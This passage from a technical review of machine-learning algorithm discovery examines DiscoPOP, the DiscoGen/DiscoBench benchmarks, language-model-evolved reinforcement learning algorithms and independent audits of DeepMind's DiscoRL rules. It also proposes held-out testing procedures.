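where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1. Throughout the search $\beta$ was 0.05, so $w$ was simply $\sigma(\rho)$, which rises from about 0.05 to 0.95 as $\rho$ goes from −3 to 3. With $\beta = 2.5$, the same rise takes place between −0.06 and 0.06. When the researchers tried other values of $\beta$ on a task of writing positive film reviews, training struggled to converge at 0.01 and below and at 2.5 and above. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. The researchers think the likely reason is that the search never used any other $\beta$.

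*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that DiscoPOP's search scored losses directly on the final task. Its method instead finds a loss on simulated robots in MuJoCo and then uses it to fine-tune language models, which is a much more distant transfer.

### DiscoGen and DiscoBench

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a stricter test. Its program, DiscoGen, generates discovery tasks for language-model agents in 14 areas of machine learning. Each task specifies which parts of a codebase the agent should write and which datasets it can use. In reinforcement learning, a dataset is an environment. In one example, the agent writes a loss and a network architecture and gets scores on Ant and the game Freeway. The finished code then has to train reinforcement-learning agents on Pusher,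 another simulated robot task, and on Craftax.

DiscoGen at first creates only the files for the training datasets. The agent writes code, runs it and revises it until it submits a final version or runs out of time or actions. DiscoGen then creates the test code, which uses different datasets, and overwrites every file except the modules the agent was supposed to write. The agent therefore can't find the test datasets by searching the files, and can't raise its test score by altering the evaluation code.

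The number of possible tasks in an area follows from a short counting argument. Each of $d$ datasets can go in the training set, go in the test set or stay out, which gives $3^d$ arrangements. Of these, $2^d$ have no training set and $2^d$ have no test set. Subtracting both removes the arrangement with neither set twice, so 1 has to go back in. Each of $m$ modules is either editable or fixed, and at least one must be editable, which gives $2^m - 1$ choices. With $b$ versions of the codebase, three measures of success (performance, energy and time) and two starting points (working code or empty functions), the number of tasks is

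$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1)(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

Greenhouse gas prediction has two modules, four datasets and one codebase, which gives $6 \times 3 \times (81 - 32 + 1) = 900$.

The total across all areas is about 99 billion, but 98% of it comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, which has only 17 environments. The total therefore greatly overstates how many independent tests DiscoGen can provide.

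DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks. In each area, it has one task for each module and one in which the agent must write all the modules. Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight language models, with three attempts per task, and compared them with the handwritten code using Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise comparisons. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91% against the lower-rated system.

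| System | Rating on training datasets | Rating on test datasets | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten code | 1129 | 1144 | |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1031 | 998 | 65.7% |
| Devstral2 | 948 | 928 | 52.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 | 52.0% |

The handwritten code leads DeepSeek-v3.2 by 98 Elo points on the training datasets and by 146 on the test datasets, so its expected score against DeepSeek rises from about 64% to 70%. Its lead over Devstral2 also grows, but its lead over GPT-OSS shrinks. Goldie and colleagues see signs of overfitting in these ratings, but the evidence is fairly weak because each system's 95% intervals for training and test overlap, and Elo measures only how the systems compare with one another.

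The failed attempts are more convincing. Many had syntax errors, but others failed because the agent's code suited only the training datasets, for example by using fixed array sizes. The researchers also report that the algorithms with the best training scores generally did not transfer well.

Goldie and colleagues argue that contamination could not affect their results because DiscoBench was unpublished when they ran these experiments. That is true of the tasks, but the datasets and handwritten algorithms had been public for years. Hiding the names of the test datasets may not stop a model from identifying them. In one area, the training games are Breakout and Freeway from MinAtar, and the test games are Asterix and Space Invaders. A model trained on papers about MinAtar could easily guess the test games. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version with datasets they won't name publicly,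 which would help.

### Tuning the prompt on more tasks

In another experiment, Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 optimise the prompt of a DeepSeek-v3.2 agent over 30 rounds, using the agent's scores on DiscoGen tasks. The rounds used either a single task or a total of 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The researchers then tested the finished prompts on DiscoBench, including four areas they had left out of the tuning.

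| Tasks used for tuning | Familiar areas, training rating | Familiar areas, test rating | New areas, training rating | New areas, test rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

The test ratings rise with every increase in the number of tasks, while the training ratings go up and down. In the familiar areas, someone with only the training ratings would have picked the five-task prompt, which is 89 points worse than the best one on the test datasets. The single-task prompt was mostly about how to score well in Breakout, so it didn't help much elsewhere.

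In the new areas, the gain from 1 task to 30 is only 41 points, and the two intervals overlap. The experiment is decent evidence that varied tasks make a discovery agent more general. It doesn't show that any particular loss the agent writes is general, because the experiment froze the prompt rather than a loss.

### Evolving whole algorithms

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, had language models write complete learning procedures. Only the policy network, its optimiser and the surrounding training loop stayed fixed. Over ten generations, the models either rewrote one major part of an existing algorithm, guided by that algorithm's scores and errors, or combined two algorithms. When choosing which algorithms to combine, the program favoured pairs with high scores and dissimilar code.

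The researchers selected the algorithms using five environments: CartPole, Mountain Car, Acrobot, the lunar lander and the running robot. They kept the best algorithm from each of two searches with GPT-5.2 and dropped the results from Claude 4.5 Opus, which scored much lower. They then tested the two algorithms on the same five environments and on five others.

Both algorithms learn a model of the environment and use it to predict what would happen over a few steps. CG-FPD simulates many sequences of actions and trains the policy to copy the first actions of the best ones. DF-CWP-CP instead improves the policy by differentiating through the predicted steps. The table gives the average of the best returns that five agents reached during training in the five environments not used to select the algorithms. SAC is a human-designed algorithm for continuous control.

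| Environment | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

Both new algorithms did far better than PPO and SAC on Swimmer. Inverted Pendulum was too easy to show a difference between any of the algorithms. On the other three tasks, SAC beat both new algorithms, and on Walker2d even PPO got about twice the return of CG-FPD. So both new algorithms work and have one impressive result outside the selection set, but they aren't better than the handwritten ones overall.

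### What the later tuning does to the claim

Even this comparison favors the new algorithms. After evolving the algorithms, Sygkounas and colleagues gave the language model each one's code and a description of the evaluation environments, and it suggested a range for each numerical constant. They then sampled constants from these ranges, trained agents with them and reported the best results. It isn't clear whether they used one set of constants for all the environments or chose a different set for each. They don't describe a similar search for the handwritten algorithms.

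The five new environments therefore didn't affect which code was selected, but they did affect its constants. This can hide the fitting that the test should reveal. Suppose rule B had an adjustable delay $k$, so that it credited each press with the reward $k$ steps later. Tuning it in an environment with a delay of eight would set $k = 8$, and agents would reach a perfect score. The code would look general, but it would fail in an environment with a different delay unless someone tuned it again. The results support the claim that people can tune these algorithms to work in five more environments, but not that the algorithms work there without further tuning.

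The results also can't show how much the search improved transfer to new environments. Fitness rose over the generations in the selection environments, but the researchers did not test any first-generation algorithm in the new ones, so the language model's early proposals might have transferred just as well.

The prompt named the selection environments and banned the names and terminology of existing algorithms. It also banned imitation learning and cross-entropy methods, which repeatedly sample actions and move towards the best ones. CG-FPD still uses a cross-entropy method to improve its imagined sequences. It also trains a policy to copy a planner, which is very close to imitation learning. Banning names doesn't stop a model from using known methods, and may only make them harder to spot. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms recombine existing mechanisms.

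### A procedure for code written by a language model

The tester should freeze the code, along with its constants or a fixed rule for setting them, before generating the test environments. The generator should follow unpublished rules and vary properties such as delay, episode length and reward scale. DiscoGen shows that creating the test code after discovery is practical, and Gaspard's random games show that a program can generate environments that agents can learn. But neither study tested a language model's code in newly invented environments.

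It's also useful to run the same test on public benchmarks. If the candidate outperforms PPO there but does worse than PPO in new environments with similar delays, episode lengths and reward scales, knowledge of the benchmarks probably helped it. This check can miss a candidate that copied PPO's benchmark-specific choices. People developed PPO with public benchmarks too, so that candidate would perform about as well as PPO on both the benchmarks and the new environments.

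During discovery, the tester can also disguise the training environments by giving them neutral names, shuffling their observations and actions, and changing the interface. Removing the names alone isn't enough, because a model could still narrow down the environment from the number of observations and actions. Of the ten environments in the evolutionary study, only the running robot and Walker2d have 17 observations and six continuous actions. Padding the inputs with meaningless numbers would make the environments harder to identify.

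The best way to test the effect of disguising the environments' names is to run the search several times with the real names and several times without them. If the real names improve scores on public benchmarks but not in new environments, the model was probably using knowledge of the benchmarks. If they improve scores on both, the names may simply have helped the model choose a sensible method for a task such as balancing a pole. None of these studies includes this test.

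The candidate also needs to beat the algorithm the search started from, with equal tuning and in the same held-out environments, because a language model can return something close to its starting point. In the 2025 comparison described earlier, the model's best replacement for LPO was almost the same as PPO, which it had started from. Goldie and colleagues likewise found that agents that started from working code often stayed close to it.

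When a search starts from an empty file, the equivalent baseline is the set of algorithms the model proposes before it receives any scores. If the search tried 240 candidates, the tester could sample 240 independent proposals, select the one that performs best in the training environments, and compare it with the search's result in held-out environments. If the two transfer equally well, the feedback added nothing, and the result came from what the model had already learned in training. None of these studies ran this control in held-out environments.

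The last step is to look for known algorithms under new names. PADLL, from the DiscoPOP search, shows how much a name can hide. It stands for "Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss", and its formula is

$$f = 0.9\,\big(1 - 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\rho < 0\}\big)\log(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$$

The logarithm is DPO's loss. The factor in front of it is 0.9 when $\rho$ is zero or more and 0.45 when $\rho$ is negative. A small change to the learning rate would have much the same effect as the 0.9, so PADLL is essentially DPO with half as much weight on pairs where the model has shifted towards the rejected answer. This is a much smaller discovery than the name suggests, but it may still be useful, since PADLL had the highest AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4.

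For longer programs, a tester can first read the comments for signs of where the ideas came from. In one of the losses that Goldie and colleagues printed, a comment names the face-recognition technique that the agent had borrowed. The tester can then remove the comments and variable names, simplify the formulas and compare the updates with those of known algorithms on the same data. Removing unfamiliar terms one at a time shows which matter. If agents learn just as well without them, what remains may be a familiar algorithm.

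These examples show the check is necessary, but nobody in these studies measured how reliable it is. A tester could measure this by having a language model rewrite PPO with new names and a rearranged structure, then asking reviewers who don't know its origin to identify it. If they don't recognise PPO, their failure to recognise a candidate algorithm is weak evidence that the algorithm is new.

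## Judging a published result: DiscoRL

In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues claim that the rules found by DiscoRL, their discovery system at Google DeepMind, outperform many handwritten algorithms and also work well in environments that played no part in discovery. Several of the researchers had earlier developed LPG on toy environments. For DiscoRL, the team used full-scale games and produced two rules. Disco57 comes from 57 Atari games, and Disco103 from those games plus the 16 Procgen games and DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person 3D tasks.

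### The learned part and the handwritten part

An agent that trains with DiscoRL has a policy $\pi(s)$ and four other outputs. Two are vectors of predictions, $y(s)$ for the current situation and $z(s,a)$ for each possible action. Nobody decided in advance what these should predict. The other two have fixed meanings. The output $q(s,a)$ estimates the return from an action, and $p(s,a)$ is an auxiliary prediction of the policy.

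The discovered objective is a neural network, the meta-network. It reads a short stretch of experience backwards and outputs targets for the policy and the two free predictions, written with hats below. The agent then reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = D(\hat\pi, \pi) + D(\hat y, y) + D(\hat z, z) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $D$ measures the mismatch between a target and the agent's output. The last term trains $q$ and $p$ towards targets that people designed. For $q$, the target is Retrace, a standard formula that combines rewards with later value estimates and corrects for experience collected by older policies.

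The handwritten part also influences the learned part. The meta-network's inputs include advantages, which depend on value estimates, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's PyTorch conversion of the released weights. So DiscoRL relies on a handwritten critic, as MetaGenRL does. Replacing only the discovered targets with a handwritten policy loss would show how much those targets contribute.

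Like LPG, the meta-network never receives observations, although $y$ and $z$ can carry summaries of them. It is larger than LPG, with 754,778 parameters in the released version, and has a memory that persists across updates throughout an agent's training. This memory could track how long the agent has been training, which is one of the regularities LPG learned.

### Which scores test transfer

The same suite can be a training suite for one rule and held out for the other. The project page lists which is which, and *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* summarises the results:

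| Suite | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Training: interquartile mean 13.86, above earlier handwritten rules | Training: about the same |
| Procgen | **Held out:** above the published methods compared | Training: higher than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | **Held out:** below Disco103 | Training: higher than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | **Held out:** competitive | **Held out:** human level |
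| NetHack, a dungeon game | **Held out:** third on a 2021 competition leaderboard | **Held out** |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | **Held out** | **Held out:** close to MuZero, the best method |

The Atari score is the most quoted result but the least useful for judging transfer, because the meta-learner had adjusted the rule on the same 57 games. It does show that the frozen rule can train fresh agents to a very high standard. In the middle half of the results, their average lead over random play was nearly 14 times a human gamer's. This interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of results, so it could hide failures on about 14 games.

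Disco57's result on Procgen is much better evidence. The suite has different games, different visuals and program-generated levels, and the rule still outperformed strong published methods. NetHack is even less like Atari, and the agents learned it without handmade subtasks or extra rewards. However, the NetHack leaderboard rank only compares DiscoRL with systems that the 2021 entrants built on their own budgets. It shows that the agents became good at NetHack, but not that the learning rule was the reason.

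Disco103 was trained on Procgen and DMLab-30, so its higher scores there are expected. Only its results on Crafter and Sokoban help show whether it is general. But all four suites are games with a fixed list of discrete actions, which the summary of the paper lists as a limitation.

### Tuning, seeds and selection

The researchers tuned the settings of the discovery process only on training environments, as they should have. But when they trained agents on the held-out benchmarks, they chose the learning rate from three values based on those same benchmarks. This is fair if the competing methods had a similar choice, but the held-out scores still reflect a little tuning as well as the rule.

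The size of the possible inflation depends on how many scores each choice rests on. Suppose that the three rates are equally good and that agents' normalised scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of three noisy averages is on average 0.85 standard errors too high. Most suites had two agents per environment, so a single choice for all of Procgen would rest on 32 scores, and the inflation would be

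$$0.85 \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{32}} \approx 0.015$$

For a single environment such as Crafter, two agents would give $0.85 \times 0.1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.06$. This is probably too small to explain the lead on Procgen, but it could matter in a close comparison on one game.

Two agents per environment are enough to estimate an average over a whole suite, but too few to tell which games the rule works in. The project page describes one discovery run for each rule and mentions no repeats, so we don't know how much results vary between discovery runs. Comparing Disco57 with Disco103 doesn't measure this variation, because they had different training sets.

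The best Atari rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, the equivalent of three ordinary training runs. Calling it the best implies a comparison between saved versions. If that comparison used Atari scores, the Atari score of 13.86 is slightly inflated, but Procgen is still a held-out test. If Crafter, NetHack or Sokoban scores played any part in choosing Disco103, those suites were not fully held out.

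### More games and better games

The *Nature* paper reports that performance on Procgen rose as the researchers used more Atari games for discovery. This is one of the better arguments for generality, because the improvement appeared in a different suite.

The result has the same weakness as the early LPG experiment with three training sets. More games can also mean more varied games and more total experience. Oh and colleagues say performance increases with all of these, so isolating the effect of one requires holding the others fixed. The step from Disco57 to Disco103 is even harder to interpret. It added two suites, raised the number of parallel agents from 128 to 206, and nearly doubled the computation, from about 66,000 to 123,000 TPU core-hours. The better scores on Crafter may come from more varied training environments, more computation, or a luckier run.

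Another experiment compared a rule discovered on Atari with one discovered on grid worlds. The Atari rule did better, which the researchers take as support for using complex environments. But they tested both rules only on Atari, so the comparison fills one column of a transfer matrix, and only the Atari rule was discovered on that column's games. It may have done better because complex games produce more general rules, or because it was already fitted to Atari. Training new agents with each rule on Procgen or Crafter would separate these explanations without further discovery.

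### Bootstrapping and the free predictions

The developers also examined what Disco57 computes. Its free predictions often spike shortly before important events such as large rewards. They also carry information about how random the policy will be later, and they depend on different parts of the picture than the policy and the value estimate do. When the developers disturbed the agent's predictions at later steps, the targets for earlier steps changed considerably, which means that the rule bootstraps.

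This is good evidence against a fixed delay like rule B's, but weaker evidence against subtler kinds of fitting. Oh and colleagues say that the predictions identify events on "moderate time-scales", which might suit the pace of Atari games. A tester could check this by slowing a game down, so that every event takes two, four or eight times as many steps, and comparing how much performance Disco57 and a handwritten algorithm lose.

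Luo ran an independent removal test by training new agents with the released Disco103. He switched off the loss terms for $y$, $z$ and $p$, so the agents no longer learned these outputs. On an 8-by-8 version of Catch, the average score in the second half of training fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. On a 16-by-16 grid, it fell from 0.96 to 0.05, so testing only the small grid would have wrongly suggested that the predictions had little effect.

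Removing the free predictions and the handwritten $p$ together can't show which of them is needed on the larger grid. The test covers only the frozen rule, and a new discovery run might find a rule that works without these outputs. Luo also points out that the developers' analysis of predictions and bootstrapping concerns Disco57. Disco103 has different weights, so it may not work in the same way.

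### Changing the size of rewards

Luo's 2026 audit comes closest to the controlled tests that this subject needs, because it changes one property at a time. In one experiment he multiplied all rewards in Catch by a constant. He compared the full rule with a version whose long-term memory he erased after every update, and another whose running averages he froze at the start. These averages normalise advantages and prediction errors, and people designed them. CatchLong is a variant with longer episodes. The scores average the last fifth of training, with 1 for perfect play and 0 for random play:

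| Reward multiplier | Catch, full rule | Catch, memory erased | Catch, averages frozen | CatchLong, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.144 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.741 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.176 | 0.996 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.961 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

On Catch, the full rule works across reward scales that differ by a factor of a million. The handwritten A2C, without reward normalisation, scored 0.993 at the normal scale, 0.008 at a thousandth of it and 0.002 at a thousand times it. So Disco103 is not simply fitted to the reward scale of its training games. But the learned memory doesn't fully explain this result, because the rule also fails at the smallest scales when the handwritten averages stop updating.

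The last column shows why combinations need testing. Disco103 handles longer episodes at the normal reward scale and tiny rewards on ordinary Catch, but it does badly when episodes are longer and rewards are tiny. It had a similar problem with small rewards in MinAtar's Freeway, where agents kept only about 15% to 17% of their usual reward rate at reward multipliers of 0.1 and 0.01, although their rate did not fall in MinAtar's Breakout.

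The memory does not seem to work mainly as a clock. On a 24-by-24 grid, Luo froze the memory after 400 of 20,000 updates, and agents still finished with a score of 0.951, compared with 0.974 for the full rule and 0.790 when he kept erasing it. So a useful setting acquired early is nearly enough. But these runs lasted 1.16 million steps, and Gaspard notes that agents in the original discovery ran for 20 to 200 million. A dependence on training length could still appear at that scale.

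Episode endings are another regularity that a rule could rely on. When Luo hid the end-of-episode signal in Catch, Disco103's score stayed at about 0.997, while A2C's fell from 0.996 to 0.001. In a continuing version without resets, Disco103 scored 0.939 and DQN 0.769. On Tracking, where the agent follows a moving target indefinitely, DQN scored 0.964 and Disco103 0.731. Disco103 doesn't seem to need episodes, though it isn't the best rule for every task without them.

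### Comparisons with handwritten algorithms

On the 24-by-24 grid, Disco103 and A2C had similar final scores, with a difference of 0.009 (interval −0.019 to 0.024). With a learning rate of 0.01, Disco103 got close to its final score after about 133,000 steps, compared with 351,000 for A2C. With a rate of 0.0003, Disco103 finished slightly higher, at 0.995, but took 500,000 steps, so which algorithm looks faster depends on the learning rate.

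Disco103 had no advantage in exploration. DeepSea is a grid in which only one long sequence of moves reaches the reward, and the sequence lengthens with depth. At depth 14, 6 of 15 runs with Disco103 ever found the reward, compared with 12 of 15 for A2C and 5 of 15 for DQN. A random policy given the same number of episodes found it in 75 of 100 attempts, so learning made Disco103's agents less likely to find it. DQN also did poorly, so this looks like a weakness that discovery failed to remove rather than one specific to the rule's training games. Disco103 also trailed DQN on four of the six human-designed tasks in Gaspard's comparison.

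A single detail of the handwritten part can change such comparisons. Luo found that an earlier version of his code read one coefficient of the Retrace formula a step too late. Disco103 trailed A2C by 0.39 on the 24-by-24 grid with that version, but the gap was 0.02 with the reference version. The first result alone would have looked like evidence against the discovered rule.

Luo's Atari experiment calls for similar caution. He trained 30 agents on Pong, and none improved by even two points. Pong is one of Disco103's training games, so this can't be a failure of transfer. After a million steps, the first layer of the network no longer responded to any of the 18 test images, which suggests that the network and its settings caused the failure. The agents also had far less training than those in DiscoRL's own tests.

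### Environments with another learner

In the games used for discovery, the rules of the environment stay the same while the agent learns. Luo and Li tested Disco103 with a teammate that was learning too. This is a property that none of DiscoRL's training suites has, and it makes the score harder to interpret, because a team can improve through either member. Let $J_{00}$ be the return of the untrained pair, $J_{10}$ the return when only the main agent has its trained policy, $J_{01}$ the return when only the teammate has, and $J_{11}$ the return of the trained pair. Then

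$$J_{11} - J_{00} = (J_{10} - J_{00}) + (J_{01} - J_{00}) + (J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00})$$

The first bracket is the main agent's own improvement, the second is the teammate's, and the third is what they gain only as a pair. In a navigation task with simulated robots, teams with Disco103 gained 1.066 after about 131,000 steps. The main agent's own part was −0.119, meaning it had become slightly worse with its original partner. The team's gain came from the teammate and from habits that suited that pair.

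After eight times as much training, Disco103's teams finished 0.087 ahead of those trained with MAPPO, and its agents improved by 0.133 more with ten unfamiliar partners. The intervals for both differences lie above zero. As in the learning-rate comparison, an early reading would have given the wrong order.

In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, training with either algorithm made agents score worse with unfamiliar partners, though Disco103 did less damage. After training, MAPPO's agents earned 18.49 with their own partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, where Disco103's agents earned 9.96. MAPPO's score with unfamiliar partners had fallen by 9.81 points from its level before training. Disco103's change was better by 6.43, so its score must have fallen by about 3.4 points. As in Luo and Li's other comparisons with MAPPO, the learned rule may not account for all of Disco103's advantage.

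### What has been replicated

These audits tested the released Disco103, which Luo also reimplemented in PyTorch. His version's outputs matched the original's to within about 0.002%, and agents learned well with it. Disco103 therefore doesn't depend on one programming framework, whereas such dependence was a worry with DPO.

Oh and colleagues released the discovery code along with the weights, but repeating the discovery would take a lot of compute. The run that produced Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. Gaspard's much smaller GREMLIN run shows that the procedure can produce a working rule elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how a full rerun would turn out.

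The evidence that DiscoRL transfers is good by the standards of the field, and the evidence is stronger for the frozen rules than for the method that found them. The table lists the main claims separately because each would need a different experiment to settle it.

| Claim | Main evidence | Remaining rival explanation | Experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco57 trains agents well outside Atari | Procgen, Crafter and NetHack | The suites share a pace, a reward pattern or another regularity with Atari | Fix the rule and learning rate, then vary delay, episode length and reward scale in newly generated games, with rule B as a check |
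| The discovered targets beat handwritten losses | Atari score of 13.86; lead on Procgen | Fitting to Atari; the network, value target or tuning | Replace only the targets with a handwritten policy loss, tune both equally and test on held-out suites |
| More training games give a more general rule | Procgen scores rise with the number of Atari games; Disco103 on Crafter | More experience, more computation or a lucky run | Draw random sets of games of several sizes, match total experience and repeat each discovery |
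| Complex games are better for discovery than grid worlds | The Atari rule beats the grid-world rule on Atari | The Atari rule had trained on Atari | Test both rules on Procgen and Crafter |
| The free predictions support general bootstrapping | Disturbed predictions change earlier targets; removal causes collapse on a large Catch grid | Time scales fitted to Atari; dependence on the handwritten $p$ | Slow the games down, and remove $y$, $z$ and $p$ separately |
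| Disco103 copes with any reward scale | A millionfold range on Catch | Success depends on short episodes and handwritten averages | Cross reward scale with episode length in several games, with equal normalisation for the baselines |
| The method reliably finds good rules | Disco57, Disco103 and, more weakly, GREMLIN | Each came from a single favourable run | Run discovery at least five times on one training set and report every resulting rule |
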